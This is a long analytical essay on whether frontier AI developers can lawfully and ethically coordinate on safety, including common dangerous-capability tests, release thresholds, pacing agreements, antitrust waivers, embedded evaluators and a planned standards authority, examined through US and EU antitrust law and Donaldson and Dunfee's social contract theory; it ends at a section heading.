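Developers could agree to use the same test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. If each remains free to decide what to do about the result, the agreement still restricts competition only slightly, and customers gain because they can compare models. OpenAI and Anthropic moved towards a common test in 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models.

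A common test can also shut competitors out. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court said that companies which agree on a product standard implicitly agree not to make certain products. It added that private safety standards can benefit competition if they rest on objective expert judgment and if the procedure keeps members with an economic interest from biasing the result. This is why most lower courts apply the rule of reason to these standards. The Court's two conditions resemble the claim that substantive norms need evidence while procedural norms can rest on agreement. But a court would not take the members' consent as proof that the procedure was fair, because a biased standard usually hurts people who did not consent to it.

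A shared evaluator could also create antitrust risk if it pools developers' private information. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a federal appeals court revived a suit against casino hotels in Atlantic City. The hotels had allegedly given current, nonpublic data on prices and occupancy to the same software company, each knowing that the others were doing the same. Another appeals court had rejected a similar case about Las Vegas hotels the year before. According to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026), both decisions depended on whether the software pooled the competitors' private information. These cases concerned hotel data rather than AI training plans, but an evaluator who works inside several developers would be wise to keep what it learns from each separate. The law firm Holland & Knight notes that each developer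 can hire its own evaluators, so Amodei's first step, the embedded evaluators, need not involve rivals.

The legal risk rises sharply if developers agree to punish a company that refuses the test. In *Fashion Originators' Guild of America v. FTC* (1941), the Supreme Court held that dress manufacturers had acted illegally by jointly boycotting shops that sold copies of their designs. O'Keefe cites the case to show that correcting a market failure doesn't generally excuse anticompetitive behaviour. A court might take much the same view if developers persuaded cloud companies to deny computing power to a rival that skipped its tests. This limit on joint punishment is a serious problem, because experience with Responsible Care suggested that self-regulation rarely works without sanctions. Developers can still legally respond to a cheat by competing harder, which is the punishment in the repeated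 prisoner's dilemma, but this also harms the public.

### A joint refusal to release models above a threshold

If developers agreed not to release any model that can break into a defended network by itself, a court would see competitors jointly refusing to sell something customers may want. A plaintiff would argue that the agreement is an output restriction or a boycott, and therefore illegal per se. The developers would ask the court to apply the rule of reason, on the grounds that the agreement is a safety standard that keeps a defective product off the market.

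O'Keefe makes the best case for the developers. A professional society of AI engineers could adopt an ethical rule against building unsafe AI, much as medical ethics forbids unscientific treatments. In *Wilk v. American Medical Association* (1983), a federal appeals court considered a rule against doctors associating professionally with chiropractors. The association said the rule protected scientific medicine, and the court found this reason novel and delicate enough not to condemn the rule per se. The association later lost under the rule of reason. O'Keefe considers a similar argument plausible for AI but does not claim it would win.

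His argument is weaker for an agreement among companies. Individual engineers arguably have no financial interest in banning unsafe AI, but companies profit or lose directly when a rival has to hold a model back. He also distinguishes a ban on a defective product from a limit on how much the industry sells. That distinction is harder to maintain for a capability threshold, since greater capability is much of what developers compete to offer. A court could most readily accept the justification that a specific, demonstrated defect makes the model dangerous to its buyers. A threshold would have the best chance of being upheld if independent experts set it on that ground and developers could choose how to meet it.

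Much also depends on who promises what to whom. Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, and all of them pause work on similar models when one fails. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme:

- Each developer decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure but without any commitment. Felstead sees little antitrust concern here.
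- The developers sign a contract with one another to pause. He sees a considerable risk that a court would condemn this per se.
- Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tells all of them to pause when one model fails. One company's failed test would still halt another company's work, so this may count as a coordinated restriction too, although an independent auditor and objective tests would strengthen the case for the rule of reason.
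- A law requires the pause. Developers that obey it do not violate antitrust law.

The pause could be the same length and follow the same test result in all four versions. Their legal treatment would still differ because it depends on whether competitors made the decision together, as well as on whether the decision was a good one.

### A pacing agreement

A pacing agreement goes further by slowing the growth of capabilities in general until safety work catches up. It would restrict models before anyone has built them or found them dangerous. According to Holland & Knight, Amodei suggested that developers could coordinate limits on computing power for training, the kinds of training runs they carry out, and the use of AI to improve AI. A court could see each of these as an agreement to produce less or to delay production. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about college football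 broadcasts, the Supreme Court called restrictions on output "paradigmatic" examples of what the Sherman Act was meant to prevent.

Felstead describes two arguments that the developers could draw from the same decision. Courts may avoid the per se rule when they have little experience with a type of arrangement, and they have none with pacing agreements. They may also avoid it when competitors have to cooperate for the product to exist, as sports teams must agree on the rules of the game. The second argument looks weak for AI because developers have been selling frontier models for years without a pacing agreement.

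Holland & Knight describe the choice between the two standards as decisive for pacing agreements. Developers would lose under the stricter standard, but they could also lose under the rule of reason. They would need to show that their agreement benefits competition, when their main reason for slowing down is that competition has become too dangerous, which is the same argument the engineers made. The firm suggests that developers would fare better if they jointly invested in safety research while each set its own timetable. This would be useful, but developers would still worry as much about their rivals' timetables.

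On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. They allege that the companies agreed to slow down, largely on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and the other leaders publicly endorsed it, and that this reduces the value of a subscription. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026) or to companies asking the government for regulation (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). Their complaint is that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous" (quoted in CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google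 made illegal deal*).

The law of 1978 favors the plaintiffs, but they may struggle with the facts. Three executives praised a rival's essay, but that doesn't necessarily mean they agreed to anything, and they and Amodei differed about what slowing down would involve. The plaintiffs must also show that they lost something. According to Legal 500, a judge recently dismissed consumers' claims that Google's search agreements had held back innovation, because the consumers had no evidence that better search engines would otherwise have been available. Subscribers complaining about missing AI models could have the same difficulty. In late October the parties were still arguing over SpaceXAI's attempt to move its part of the dispute to arbitration (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*).

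### The available protection and its gaps

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research ventures and, since 2004, organisations that develop standards under the rule of reason. Plaintiffs in antitrust cases can normally claim three times their losses, but only their actual losses against a venture that has notified the government. A joint laboratory for safety research could benefit from the Act. Felstead raises the possibility that a shared auditor might count as a standards organisation but leaves the question open. A venture can still lose under the rule of reason, however, and an agreement to do less research is not a joint research venture. The limit on damages protects a standards organisation but not the competing companies that take part in its work.

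Companies also had official guidance until December 2024, when the Department of Justice and the FTC withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration among competitors. The guidelines described "safety zones" where the agencies would normally leave a collaboration alone. The agencies opened an inquiry into a replacement in February 2026 and stopped taking comments in May, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*. They were still working on it in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). One proposal from outside the government would protect research collaborations below a 25% market share. That would suit small developers, but an agreement covering most of the frontier would presumably exceed the limit. On 3 December the Department of Justice announced guidance on AI, but STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026) describes it as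 guidance for prosecutors evaluating a company's own compliance programme, which is a different subject from agreements between companies.

The antitrust protection proposed in Congress is mostly for sharing information. A draft House bill of June 2026 would renew the Cybersecurity Act of 2015, which protects companies that share information about vulnerabilities and incidents, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026). A bill that Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed in July would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to steal data. By September it had become part of the annual defence bill, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure* reports from Bloomberg.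 On this description, the bill would cover the warnings that are already least likely to be illegal and would leave a joint threshold or a pacing agreement as exposed to antitrust challenge as it is now.

Developers can also ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a plan. Mondaq cautions that agencies control only their own enforcement and cannot create an exemption that Congress has not passed. Courts may find an agency's view persuasive, but private plaintiffs can still sue, as the subscribers did.

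European Union law also poses difficulties. It prohibits "concerted practices" as well as agreements, and Mayer Brown reports that the European Commission, discussing pricing algorithms, says it can act on an exchange of information without proving a formal agreement. Under that approach, public endorsements followed by private talks could carry more risk in Europe than in the United States. A 2023 EU regulation favours joint research and development because such work tends to bring better products to market sooner, whereas a pacing agreement is meant to delay them.

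### The dispute over a waiver

In his September essay, Amodei asked the government to mediate between the companies, or at least to issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Three days later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* reports that he cited airlines as a precedent for competitors helping one another with safety.

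The two companies may have had different agreements in mind. According to Asianet Newsable, the talks Lehane described seemed to concern cooperation on safety, not a general slowdown. Lehane is probably right that threat warnings and common tests need no waiver. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said much the same about legitimate safety work, and Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks existing law leaves more room than the debate suggests. But Amodei also wanted companies to coordinate on limits to progress, and the case law gives him good reason to want protection for that. A waiver that covered only conversations would not be enough, since the companies would still have to act on what they agreed. By October, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow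 a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig (2026) in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

That headline quotes FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, who said he would be "deeply suspicious" of such requests. He thinks the companies want barriers to protect them from challengers. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports similar worries among lawmakers and smaller technology companies, and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse". According to aicentral, a safety threshold could act as such a barrier because a company that helps set it gains influence over when its competitors' models may pass.

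Critics often combine this complaint with the charge that the developers are forming a cartel, but a rule can harm customers without harming smaller rivals, or harm smaller rivals without harming customers. A cap on the most capable models would deprive customers of better products while giving smaller developers time to catch up. Expensive tests for every model might give customers safer products but drive small developers out. The cartel charge therefore applies mainly to a pacing agreement, and the worry about barriers mainly to costly standards. Both objections can hold even if the executives are sincere, because someone who fears a catastrophe can still design a rule that happens to suit their own company. This is a good reason to let outsiders set the threshold.

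For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of antitrust experts in November whether cooperation to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities needs special protection. Most opposed an exemption but would welcome guidance from the agencies. One said industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another warned that new technology could make an exemption written by Congress obsolete, and thought agencies could more easily amend or withdraw guidance. At least one, worried about a slippery slope, wanted an exemption or guidance for any explicit coordination.

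The panel's preference for guidance makes sense for common tests and shared warnings, where companies mainly need reassurance, but it is less convincing for a slowdown. One contributor objected that agencies weighing lost competition against greater safety would be doing what the engineers' case arguably forbids, and could then hardly refuse to weigh other social goals. If so, the agencies could promise in guidance not to sue over a pacing agreement, but they could not make it lawful. Congress could do that by passing an exemption, or it could require a slowdown by law. Another contributor preferred the second option, regulation in advance, arguing that the major developers had already shown that their incentives do not lead them to prevent these risks. Developers would then not need one another's agreement to slow down, but the government would have to decide what pace is too fast.

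## The social contract theory of business norms

Even when an agreement is lawful, a developer needs a reason to keep it if breaking it would be to its advantage. A government can supply one by penalizing violations, but Donaldson and Dunfee looked for a moral reason. In a 1994 article and a 1999 book, *Ties That Bind*, they argued that companies can have an obligation to one another to follow norms that no law requires. Their *Precis for Ties that Bind* (2000) describes companies, industries and whole economic systems as moral communities, whose often unspoken understandings work like contracts.

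### One imagined contract and many real ones

The theory starts from a thought experiment. Everyone in the world who takes part in economic life meets to settle the ground rules of business ethics. They bring the moral convictions they grew up with, but they don't write a detailed code. Nobody can know the right rules for an industry without knowing a good deal about that industry, and people want to be free to join communities whose rules suit them. Donaldson and Dunfee think that they would settle on four terms:

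1. A community may make ethical norms for its own members. The room this leaves is its "moral free space".
2. These norms must rest on the members' consent, and members must be free to object and to leave.
3. A norm that conflicts with a hypernorm binds nobody.
4. When the norms of two communities conflict, priority rules in keeping with the other terms decide between them.

This is the macrosocial contract. Nobody has signed it, and its authority rests on the assumption that any rational person would.

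Microsocial contracts are the agreements that communities make in their moral free space. They are real agreements, though usually informal. Dunfee began with these contracts and was stressing what he called "extant social contracts" as early as 1991, according to *Community, business ethics, and global capitalism*. Scherer (2015) explains in *Can Hypernorms Be Justified?* that the community may be a single corporation, an industry, a trade association or a nation. If AI developers come to expect that whoever first finds a way around a common safeguard will warn the others, they have a microsocial contract, even if nobody wrote it down.

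According to the theory, the real contracts within an industry are binding because of an imagined one, in which rational people would have allowed communities to make norms. A developer therefore has a reason to follow its industry's norm, because it belongs to a community whose members accept that norm. This argument works only if the members really do accept it.

### The test of an authentic norm

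Donaldson and Dunfee call a norm authentic when it passes a test of acceptance. Scharding and Warren (2023), in *When Workplace Norms Conflict*, quote the version from the 1994 article. A norm is authentic for a community in a recurring situation if and only if

- most members approve of complying with it in that situation,
- most members disapprove of departing from it, and
- well over half of the members who meet the situation comply.

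The test covers both attitudes and conduct, because people may praise a rule without following it, or follow a rule they resent.

Members must also be free to object (voice) and free to leave (exit). Without voice, a majority might follow a norm only because a dictator made them. Exit matters because Donaldson and Dunfee want an authentic norm to bind even members who dislike it. On their view, someone who could leave but stays has consented. A frontier developer could therefore be obliged to follow a norm it had argued and voted against.

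Scharding and Warren point out that the theory identifies no authentic norm when attitudes and conduct diverge. They imagine a company that keeps women out of executive posts although most of its employees disapprove. Excluding women is not an authentic norm, because most employees disapprove of it, and including them isn't one either, because the company doesn't do it. Frontier developers may be in the same position over the pace of their work. In September 2026 the heads of four of them endorsed a slower pace, but that did not make it the industry's practice. If those statements were sincere and most developers agree with them, the theory identifies no authentic norm for or against racing.

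Scharding and Warren propose filling this gap by asking whether anyone affected by a practice has good reason to veto it. The objector must be willing to cooperate with the others, who must be able to understand and share the reason. "This exposes people to a danger they cannot refuse" is a much stronger candidate than "we would lose customers." Their proposal rules out special pleading, but it may allow too many vetoes. For example, a patient waiting for a drug that better AI might help to discover could object to a slowdown on grounds that anyone could share.

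### Hypernorms and where they come from

An authentic norm may still be immoral. Most people in a town might approve of racial discrimination in hiring and practise it. Donaldson and Dunfee would call that norm authentic but illegitimate, because it violates a hypernorm, the right not to be discriminated against. A norm is binding only if it is both authentic and compatible with the hypernorms.

Their book, as Scherer summarizes it, distinguishes three kinds of hypernorm. Procedural hypernorms are the rights of voice and exit. Structural hypernorms are the principles that political and social institutions need in order to work, such as the right to property, fair treatment under the law and political participation. Donaldson and Dunfee also count efficiency among these principles, because a society has to produce the goods its members need. Substantive hypernorms state what is fundamentally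 right and good.

The claim that this report is testing relies on procedural and structural hypernorms following from the contract itself, and substantive ones coming from outside it. The book supports this distinction. It treats procedural and structural hypernorms as implicit in the macrosocial contract. This makes sense because people who make local norms depend on consent have already committed themselves to voice and exit, without which consent means little. The book describes substantive hypernorms as "exogenous", meaning that the contractors already hold them before making the agreement.

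But this supports the claim about AI less than it seems to. In Donaldson and Dunfee's theory, a convergence of religious, philosophical and cultural beliefs lies outside the contract. Evidence of this convergence is about what people believe is right. It might show that every major religion condemns reckless endangerment, but it could not show that a particular model is dangerous. The claim that substantive safety norms need evidence about models therefore needs a separate argument.

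The three kinds of hypernorm also sit at a higher level than the three kinds of safety norm. A rule that gives outside evaluators 30 days with a model is procedural, but it is an ordinary industry norm that developers can adopt or drop. A procedural hypernorm would guarantee that a developer subject to the rule could object to it. Developers cannot create that guarantee by contract, because their contract has no force without it. The theory also allows substantive norms within its moral free space, where an industry may agree on what its members will and won't sell, with no evidence beyond their consent. Donaldson and Dunfee think a purely procedural morality is "too thin". So although the theory explains how a shared safety norm could bind developers, it does not itself establish that consent is enough for procedural norms but not for substantive ones.

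### When two communities disagree

A company belongs to several communities at once, and their norms can clash. Donaldson and Dunfee offer six priority rules for such cases. Under one, a community's norm governs dealings among its own members as long as it does no significant harm to outsiders. Another gives priority to the larger community's norm, and another to the more precise norm.

Suppose a developer's staff learn of a flaw that lets criminals use its model to attack hospitals. The company's custom is to say nothing, but security researchers generally expect developers to warn those at risk. Two considerations favour a warning: the company cannot rely on its own custom when silence would harm outsiders, and the researchers form the wider community.

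These are rules of thumb, and when they conflict, people still have to use judgement. Scherer adds that the rules do not rank the hypernorms. If honesty and the protection of life are both hypernorms, a developer could not use the rules to decide whether to publish a full account of how its model helped someone design a pathogen.

### Publishing a safety framework as a test case

One fairly undemanding norm among frontier developers is to publish a safety framework. Five of the nine companies (56%) in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index had done so, but the test requires well over half.

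The result depends on who belongs to the community. The five publishers are all American companies or parts of one. Three of the other four are Chinese, and the fourth, Mistral, is French. Compliance is therefore 100% among the American companies in the index and zero among the rest. The theory gives little help in choosing the boundary. Freeman and Harris (2009), in *Creating Ties That Bind*, complain that its "economic community" can mean a corporation, a state or an ordinary community. A worldwide boundary seems more suitable for safety, since the companies' models compete with one another and an accident could spread beyond the country where it began. But that boundary is based on the reach of the danger rather than on who shares an understanding, so it assumes a community that may not exist yet.

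Attitudes are harder to establish than conduct. The Seoul pledges are some evidence that the companies approve of having frameworks. Publication since then is weaker evidence, because several American states now require similar disclosures, and a company may comply with a law it dislikes. The test also requires most members to disapprove of those that publish nothing. The institute marks such companies down in its index, but it is not a developer. Better evidence would be a developer refusing to share research with a rival until the rival published, or at least openly criticising the rival for not publishing.

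**Employees** have some voice. Those who signed *Pacing the Frontier* spoke publicly about a more sensitive subject than the publication of a document. They can also resign, but an engineer who objects to what the whole industry does can escape it only by giving up frontier work, and perhaps a specialised career. More fundamentally, if the members of the community are companies, the test counts employees' opinions only where they change the company's.

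**Small developers** can complain, as Aidan Gomez of Cohere did, but that gives them little voice when others write the rules. They can exit the community by giving up frontier models. A small company that stays in the market and publishes no framework has broken the norm, not exited. A framework costs little to write, so hardly any company would have to choose between complying with this norm and leaving, but an expensive testing requirement could force that choice on several.

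The public has neither voice nor exit, because it is not a member of the industry community. Cancelling a subscription does not protect anyone from an attack on a power grid that a model helped someone carry out. Under the theory, a norm can be authentic without the public's consent. Outsiders are protected instead by the hypernorms and by the priority rule about harm to them.

On this evidence, publishing a framework may be an authentic norm among American frontier developers, if they disapprove of those that publish nothing. It is not yet one among frontier developers worldwide. The norm would only require publication, which by itself restricts a developer very little.

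### Whether hypernorms are definite enough to use

If outsiders have to rely on hypernorms, someone must be able to say what the hypernorms forbid, and several attempts to do so have gone badly. Mayer and Cava (1995), in *Social Contract Theory and Gender Discrimination*, considered a manager working in a country whose norms tolerate discrimination against women. They found no hypernorm in what Donaldson and Dunfee had written by then that would make even the most blatant discrimination there unethical. Almost everyone agrees that a company must respect human dignity, but people disagree about whether this requires giving women the chance to become executives. Dunfee later conceded, in a passage that Scherer quotes, that people applying the theory had had real difficulty identifying hypernorms.

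Freeman and Harris think hypernorms have a deeper problem. If a hypernorm is definite and overrides everything else, the theory puts an abstract principle in charge, although Donaldson and Dunfee wanted to avoid ethics not tied to any particular community. If it is a minimal value that nearly everyone accepts, such as not harming innocent people, it will rarely settle a dispute. For AI, "do not expose people to grave danger without good reason" would win wide agreement, but two developers could accept it and still disagree about releasing the same model.

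Their remedy is reflective equilibrium, a method borrowed from the philosopher John Rawls in which people adjust their principles and their judgements about cases until the two fit. Child labour seems wrong in general, but it matters whether a child works on a family farm or in a sweatshop, and whether the job leaves time for school. Comparing such cases might yield principles specific enough to use. AI developers could similarly compare releasing a hacking tool only to hospitals' security teams with selling it to anyone. The method does not guarantee that people with different interests will agree.

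Douglas (2000), in *Integrative Social Contracts Theory*, would drop hypernorms, arguing that well-designed priority rules could do everything they do more simply. Under the rule about outsiders, for example, an agreement among developers to hide serious incidents would lose its priority because it harms people outside the industry, and nobody would have to prove that a universal duty of openness exists. But the current rule wouldn't protect a community's own members. An industry norm that harmed only employees would pass, leaving them with only voice and exit as defences. A better rule might cover them too, but a rule strong enough to override an authentic norm wherever it badly harms anyone would be hard to tell apart from a hypernorm.

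### Whether imagined consent can justify anything

The main objection to the theory comes from Scherer and his colleague Guido Palazzo, who in 2007 attacked the way it justifies hypernorms. Their argument draws on the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and one can set it out in six steps:

1. A norm that is meant to bind everyone is justified only if it is acceptable to everyone concerned.
2. Only real discussion with those people can show whether it is acceptable to them.
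3. Donaldson and Dunfee reach their hypernorms by imagining a contract and looking for convergence among existing beliefs, without requiring any such discussion.
4. Their hypernorms are therefore proposals that still await justification.
5. The theory needs justified hypernorms to separate the norms that bind from those that do not.
6. So the theory cannot tell a company which norms bind it.

A defender of the theory can accept the first premise, since the macrosocial contract is meant to capture what everyone could accept. The third is also fair, because Donaldson and Dunfee considered requiring discussion with the people affected and decided that their imagined contractors would not require it. The fifth follows from their own rule that a norm binds only if it is compatible with hypernorms. Most of the disagreement is therefore about the second.

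Scherer argues that a theorist who reflects alone cannot step outside his own language and assumptions, and critics have suspected that the list of hypernorms reflects the preferences of Western academics. Scherer adds that widespread agreement on a norm doesn't solve this problem, because it doesn't show that people ought to accept the norm and may result from lobbying or power. If governments and companies everywhere came to accept a lax rule about AI after years of pressure from developers, their agreement would be poor evidence that the rule was right.

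But real discussions suffer from power and lobbying too. Habermas describes an ideal discussion as one that anyone may join, in which everyone has equal rights to take part, speaks truthfully and faces no coercion. No actual meeting has met these conditions, so if only an ideal discussion could justify a norm, no norm would be justified. If we ask instead what people would agree to in an ideal discussion, we are back to a thought experiment. Some of the people affected also cannot attend any discussion. For example, people born in 2100 may have a large stake in what developers do now, and somebody has to imagine what they would say.

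Scherer and Palazzo reply by asking for steady improvement in real democratic processes instead of perfection. This is sensible, but it makes justification a matter of degree, and a careful thought experiment might then supply some of it. The second premise therefore seems too strong. A weaker version is much harder to reject. People affected by a norm often raise objections that its drafters missed, so the norm deserves less confidence if they have never had a chance to challenge it. This weaker premise still casts doubt on any safety code that developers write without outsiders.

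The objection is also weaker against procedural hypernorms than against substantive ones. Karl-Otto Apel, another German philosopher whose work Scherer discusses, noticed that a sceptic who declares "there are no universal claims" is making a universal claim. Apel argued that anyone who enters an argument has already accepted the rules that make arguing possible. If those rules include letting others answer, they support something close to a right of voice, whatever the arguer's culture. No similarly direct argument supports a substantive hypernorm, such as a limit on what a model may do. Even the argument for voice applies only to those who argue, so a developer that releases its model and declines to discuss it does not contradict itself.

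### A revised theory, and what it gives up

Donaldson largely accepted the criticism. Replying to Scherer in 2017, he wrote that he and Dunfee had "neglected discursive requirements" and had said little about how the people affected could take part. He now thought that the best procedures for finding principles would include employee voice, dialogue with stakeholders and public conversation. He added that such conversations need to pause occasionally.

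Dirk Ulrich Gilbert and Michael Behnam had already tried to build discussion into the theory in 2009. They proposed that a hypernorm should come out of a real forum of the people it affects. Their example was the Forest Stewardship Council, in which companies and campaigning groups jointly write principles for managing forests. In 2019, Scholz, de los Reyes and Smith objected that such principles are for forestry, whereas a hypernorm must be a standard for judging the norms of every industry. By the same reasoning, the rules of an AI standards body would be industry norms rather than hypernorms, no matter how many outsiders helped write them.

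Scholz, de los Reyes and Smith suggested a different example, ISO 26000, a voluntary international standard on social responsibility. Governments, companies, unions, consumer groups and campaigners negotiated it between 2005 and 2010, and it applies to organisations of every kind. In their revised theory, a company publicly subscribes to one or more such sets of principles, which must be universal in scope and have a good claim to have come from inclusive discussion. Its managers then reject any local norm or business decision that conflicts with those principles.

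They illustrated this with Bank of America. The US Department of Labor found that the bank had used unfair and inconsistent criteria to reject qualified African American applicants in Charlotte, North Carolina. Had the bank subscribed to ISO 26000, which says organisations must look for and prevent harm to human rights, a manager would have had to reject the practice without further debate. The standard is much easier to apply than the original theory, which would have required the manager to work out where the world's religions and philosophies agree.

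The revision by Scholz, de los Reyes and Smith gives up Donaldson and Dunfee's assurance that a company acts legitimately if it follows authentic norms and violates no hypernorm. They withdraw it because a written principle can go out of date. They imagine the same bank in 1964, still subscribing to a principle of equality that permits "separate but equal" treatment. The bank could segregate its cafeterias without breaking its commitment, and it would still be acting wrongly. A company therefore has to keep listening to the people its conduct affects, even when it has followed every principle it signed. They also cite a gap in ISO 26000, which had no guidance on the ethical problems of using AI to manage staff.

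The original hypernorms were supposed to bind every company, because every rational person would have agreed to them. Scholz, de los Reyes and Smith also give up this universal reach. In their revised theory, a written set of principles binds the companies that subscribe to it. The discussion that produced ISO 26000 cannot, in their view, by itself oblige a company that neither took part nor signed. They do not say that such a company may do as it likes, and they allow that deep unwritten norms may exist.

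This is a serious drawback for competing AI developers. The developer that the others most fear is probably the one least willing to subscribe, and the revised theory gives them fewer arguments for persuading it than the original did. They could still ask it to explain its refusal. Scholz, de los Reyes and Smith think that a company can be morally compelled to subscribe when it has no justification for refusing. A developer that refused because the principles were badly drafted would have an objection the others could discuss. One that refused only because its rivals had signed, and it hoped to profit from their restraint, could hardly expect them to accept that reason.

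## Whether a contract can establish procedural and structural norms

Subscribing to a written set of principles is close to signing a contract, and competing developers may be able to accomplish a lot by contract, at least with norms about how to make decisions. Suppose one developer thinks there is a 1% chance that its next model could help someone make a biological weapon, while a rival puts the chance at 20% for a very similar model. They will probably never agree on whether such a model is safe to sell. But they could agree that the same evaluator will test both models, with the same access and deadline, and that both companies will publish the results.

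The argument from contract generalises from cases like this:

1. Developers who disagree about how dangerous their models are can still agree on how to decide what to do with them.
2. Terms for making a decision can be fair to everyone who accepts them, even if the parties disagree about the facts.
3. Companies that freely accept fair terms have an obligation to keep them.
4. Procedural and structural norms are terms for making decisions.
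5. So developers can create procedural and structural norms by consenting to them.

Similarly, companies that trade with each other can use an arbitration clause to name an arbitrator before they know what they will disagree about. A company that loses may still have to pay even if it thinks the ruling is mistaken, because it consented to the arbitrator rather than to any particular ruling.

Developers with very different beliefs can both gain from such a deal. Suppose each developer loses 1 unit of value to the time a test takes. If its model turns out to be dangerous, it loses another 10 to delay but gains 200 from catching the danger before release. A developer that puts the chance of danger at 20% expects to gain 40 and lose 3. One that puts it at 1% expects to gain 2 and lose 1.1, so it should sign too. Only a developer that puts it below about 0.5% has no reason to sign. Rivals can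 therefore agree on how to decide even when they disagree widely about the danger.

Developers with different beliefs can still judge whether a testing procedure is fair. Before testing begins, they can check that every company faces the same test, that each can answer the evaluator's findings, and that the evaluator doesn't profit from a particular result.

### A signed contract and an imagined one

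A developer that signs a contract gives the other party a claim against it if it breaks the terms. If Anthropic had promised OpenAI to admit an evaluator and then locked the evaluator out, OpenAI could complain that Anthropic had broken its word, whether or not the evaluator would have found a problem. The complaint would hold even if a better rule were available, provided Anthropic had agreed freely. A small developer that signs because its cloud supplier would otherwise cut it off has consented much less freely than its signature suggests.

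A hypothetical contract doesn't give anyone the claim that an actual promise does. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected in the 1970s that it is not a weaker sort of contract but no contract at all. Its authority comes entirely from the reasons that would have led people to agree. For outside evaluation, the reason might be that no developer knows which company will train the first really dangerous model, so each should want someone to check them all. That is a good reason even for a company that never signed anything, but such a company can answer it with reasons of its own, while a company that signed and then refuses evaluation has to explain why it broke a promise.

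In *In Defense of a Self-Disciplined, Domain-Specific Social Contract Theory of Business Ethics* (2005), Ben Wempe argued that contract theorists in business ethics should pay more attention to what they want the contract to establish and how their reasoning is supposed to establish it. He also thought that a contract model should fit the problems of the field to which it applies. For AI, this limits what an imagined meeting of developers can establish. A meeting designed to find terms that are fair among developers can show that every company should face the same test, but not how much risk the public should bear, because the public isn't represented. It also can't show that an AI model is unable to design a pathogen, because that requires testing the model.

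### Evaluators inside the companies

Developers made several real agreements in the autumn of 2026, which differ considerably in who consented to what. In September, Anthropic announced that it would embed staff from Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, to test its safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values. CNBC (2026) reported that Anthropic acknowledged there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings. Anthropic was also talking to METR and other nonprofit evaluators, which planned to test parts of the arrangement with their own money. In October, OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

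These contracts are between a developer and its evaluator. The evaluator can check whatever the contract lets it see, but it can't stop anything. Rosenbacke and colleagues found no frontier developer that had said who outside the company could halt a training run or a release. They compare the plan with bank supervision, which Amodei had cited as his model. A bank supervisor doesn't depend on the bank for its pay, follows known steps from a question to a warning to an order, and can ultimately freeze a product or block a dividend. In their view, an evaluator with a desk in the building and the right to publish has none of these safeguards or powers.

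OpenAI is not a party to Anthropic's contract with Accenture. If Anthropic ended that contract next year, OpenAI could only point out that Altman had matched Amodei's public promise in the expectation that Amodei would keep it. That expectation has some force and resembles the informal contracts that Donaldson and Dunfee had in mind, but it is much weaker than an agreement between the two companies.

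### The planned Standards Authority

The Standards Authority for Frontier AI would be an agreement between competitors. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on a standards body with its rivals, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Most of the details come from unnamed sources. According to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), a Chinese summary of the press reports, the authority would support third-party testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, turn the companies' earlier voluntary commitments into specific standards of practice, and set qualifications for auditors. The working group had not decided whether the authority would test models itself, as a centre in the US Department of Commerce does now.

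So far, three companies have agreed to work on a plan, but they have not promised to be bound by anything. The authority does not seem to have launched yet, although a news aggregator has said it has. The Information reported in September that the companies were aiming for the end of 2026 or early 2027, and there was no sign of a launch by early December.

Stan points out that nobody has said what the Standards Authority could do to a member that broke its rules. This gap looks serious in comparison with FINRA, which can fine a broker or bar it from the business. Those penalties work because American law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to FINRA, and a federal agency oversees it. The three companies are copying FINRA without such a law, so a developer that left the authority could go on selling the same model to the same customers. The companies had originally wanted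 federal involvement, but, according to Stan, a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the Trump administration.

Even a body that cannot impose penalties could establish some useful norms. Each company now decides for itself what counts as an outside audit. If the companies agreed on one definition, an evaluator could refuse a job that did not meet it. The weakness is that the companies would also decide who is qualified to audit them.

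### The White House Accord

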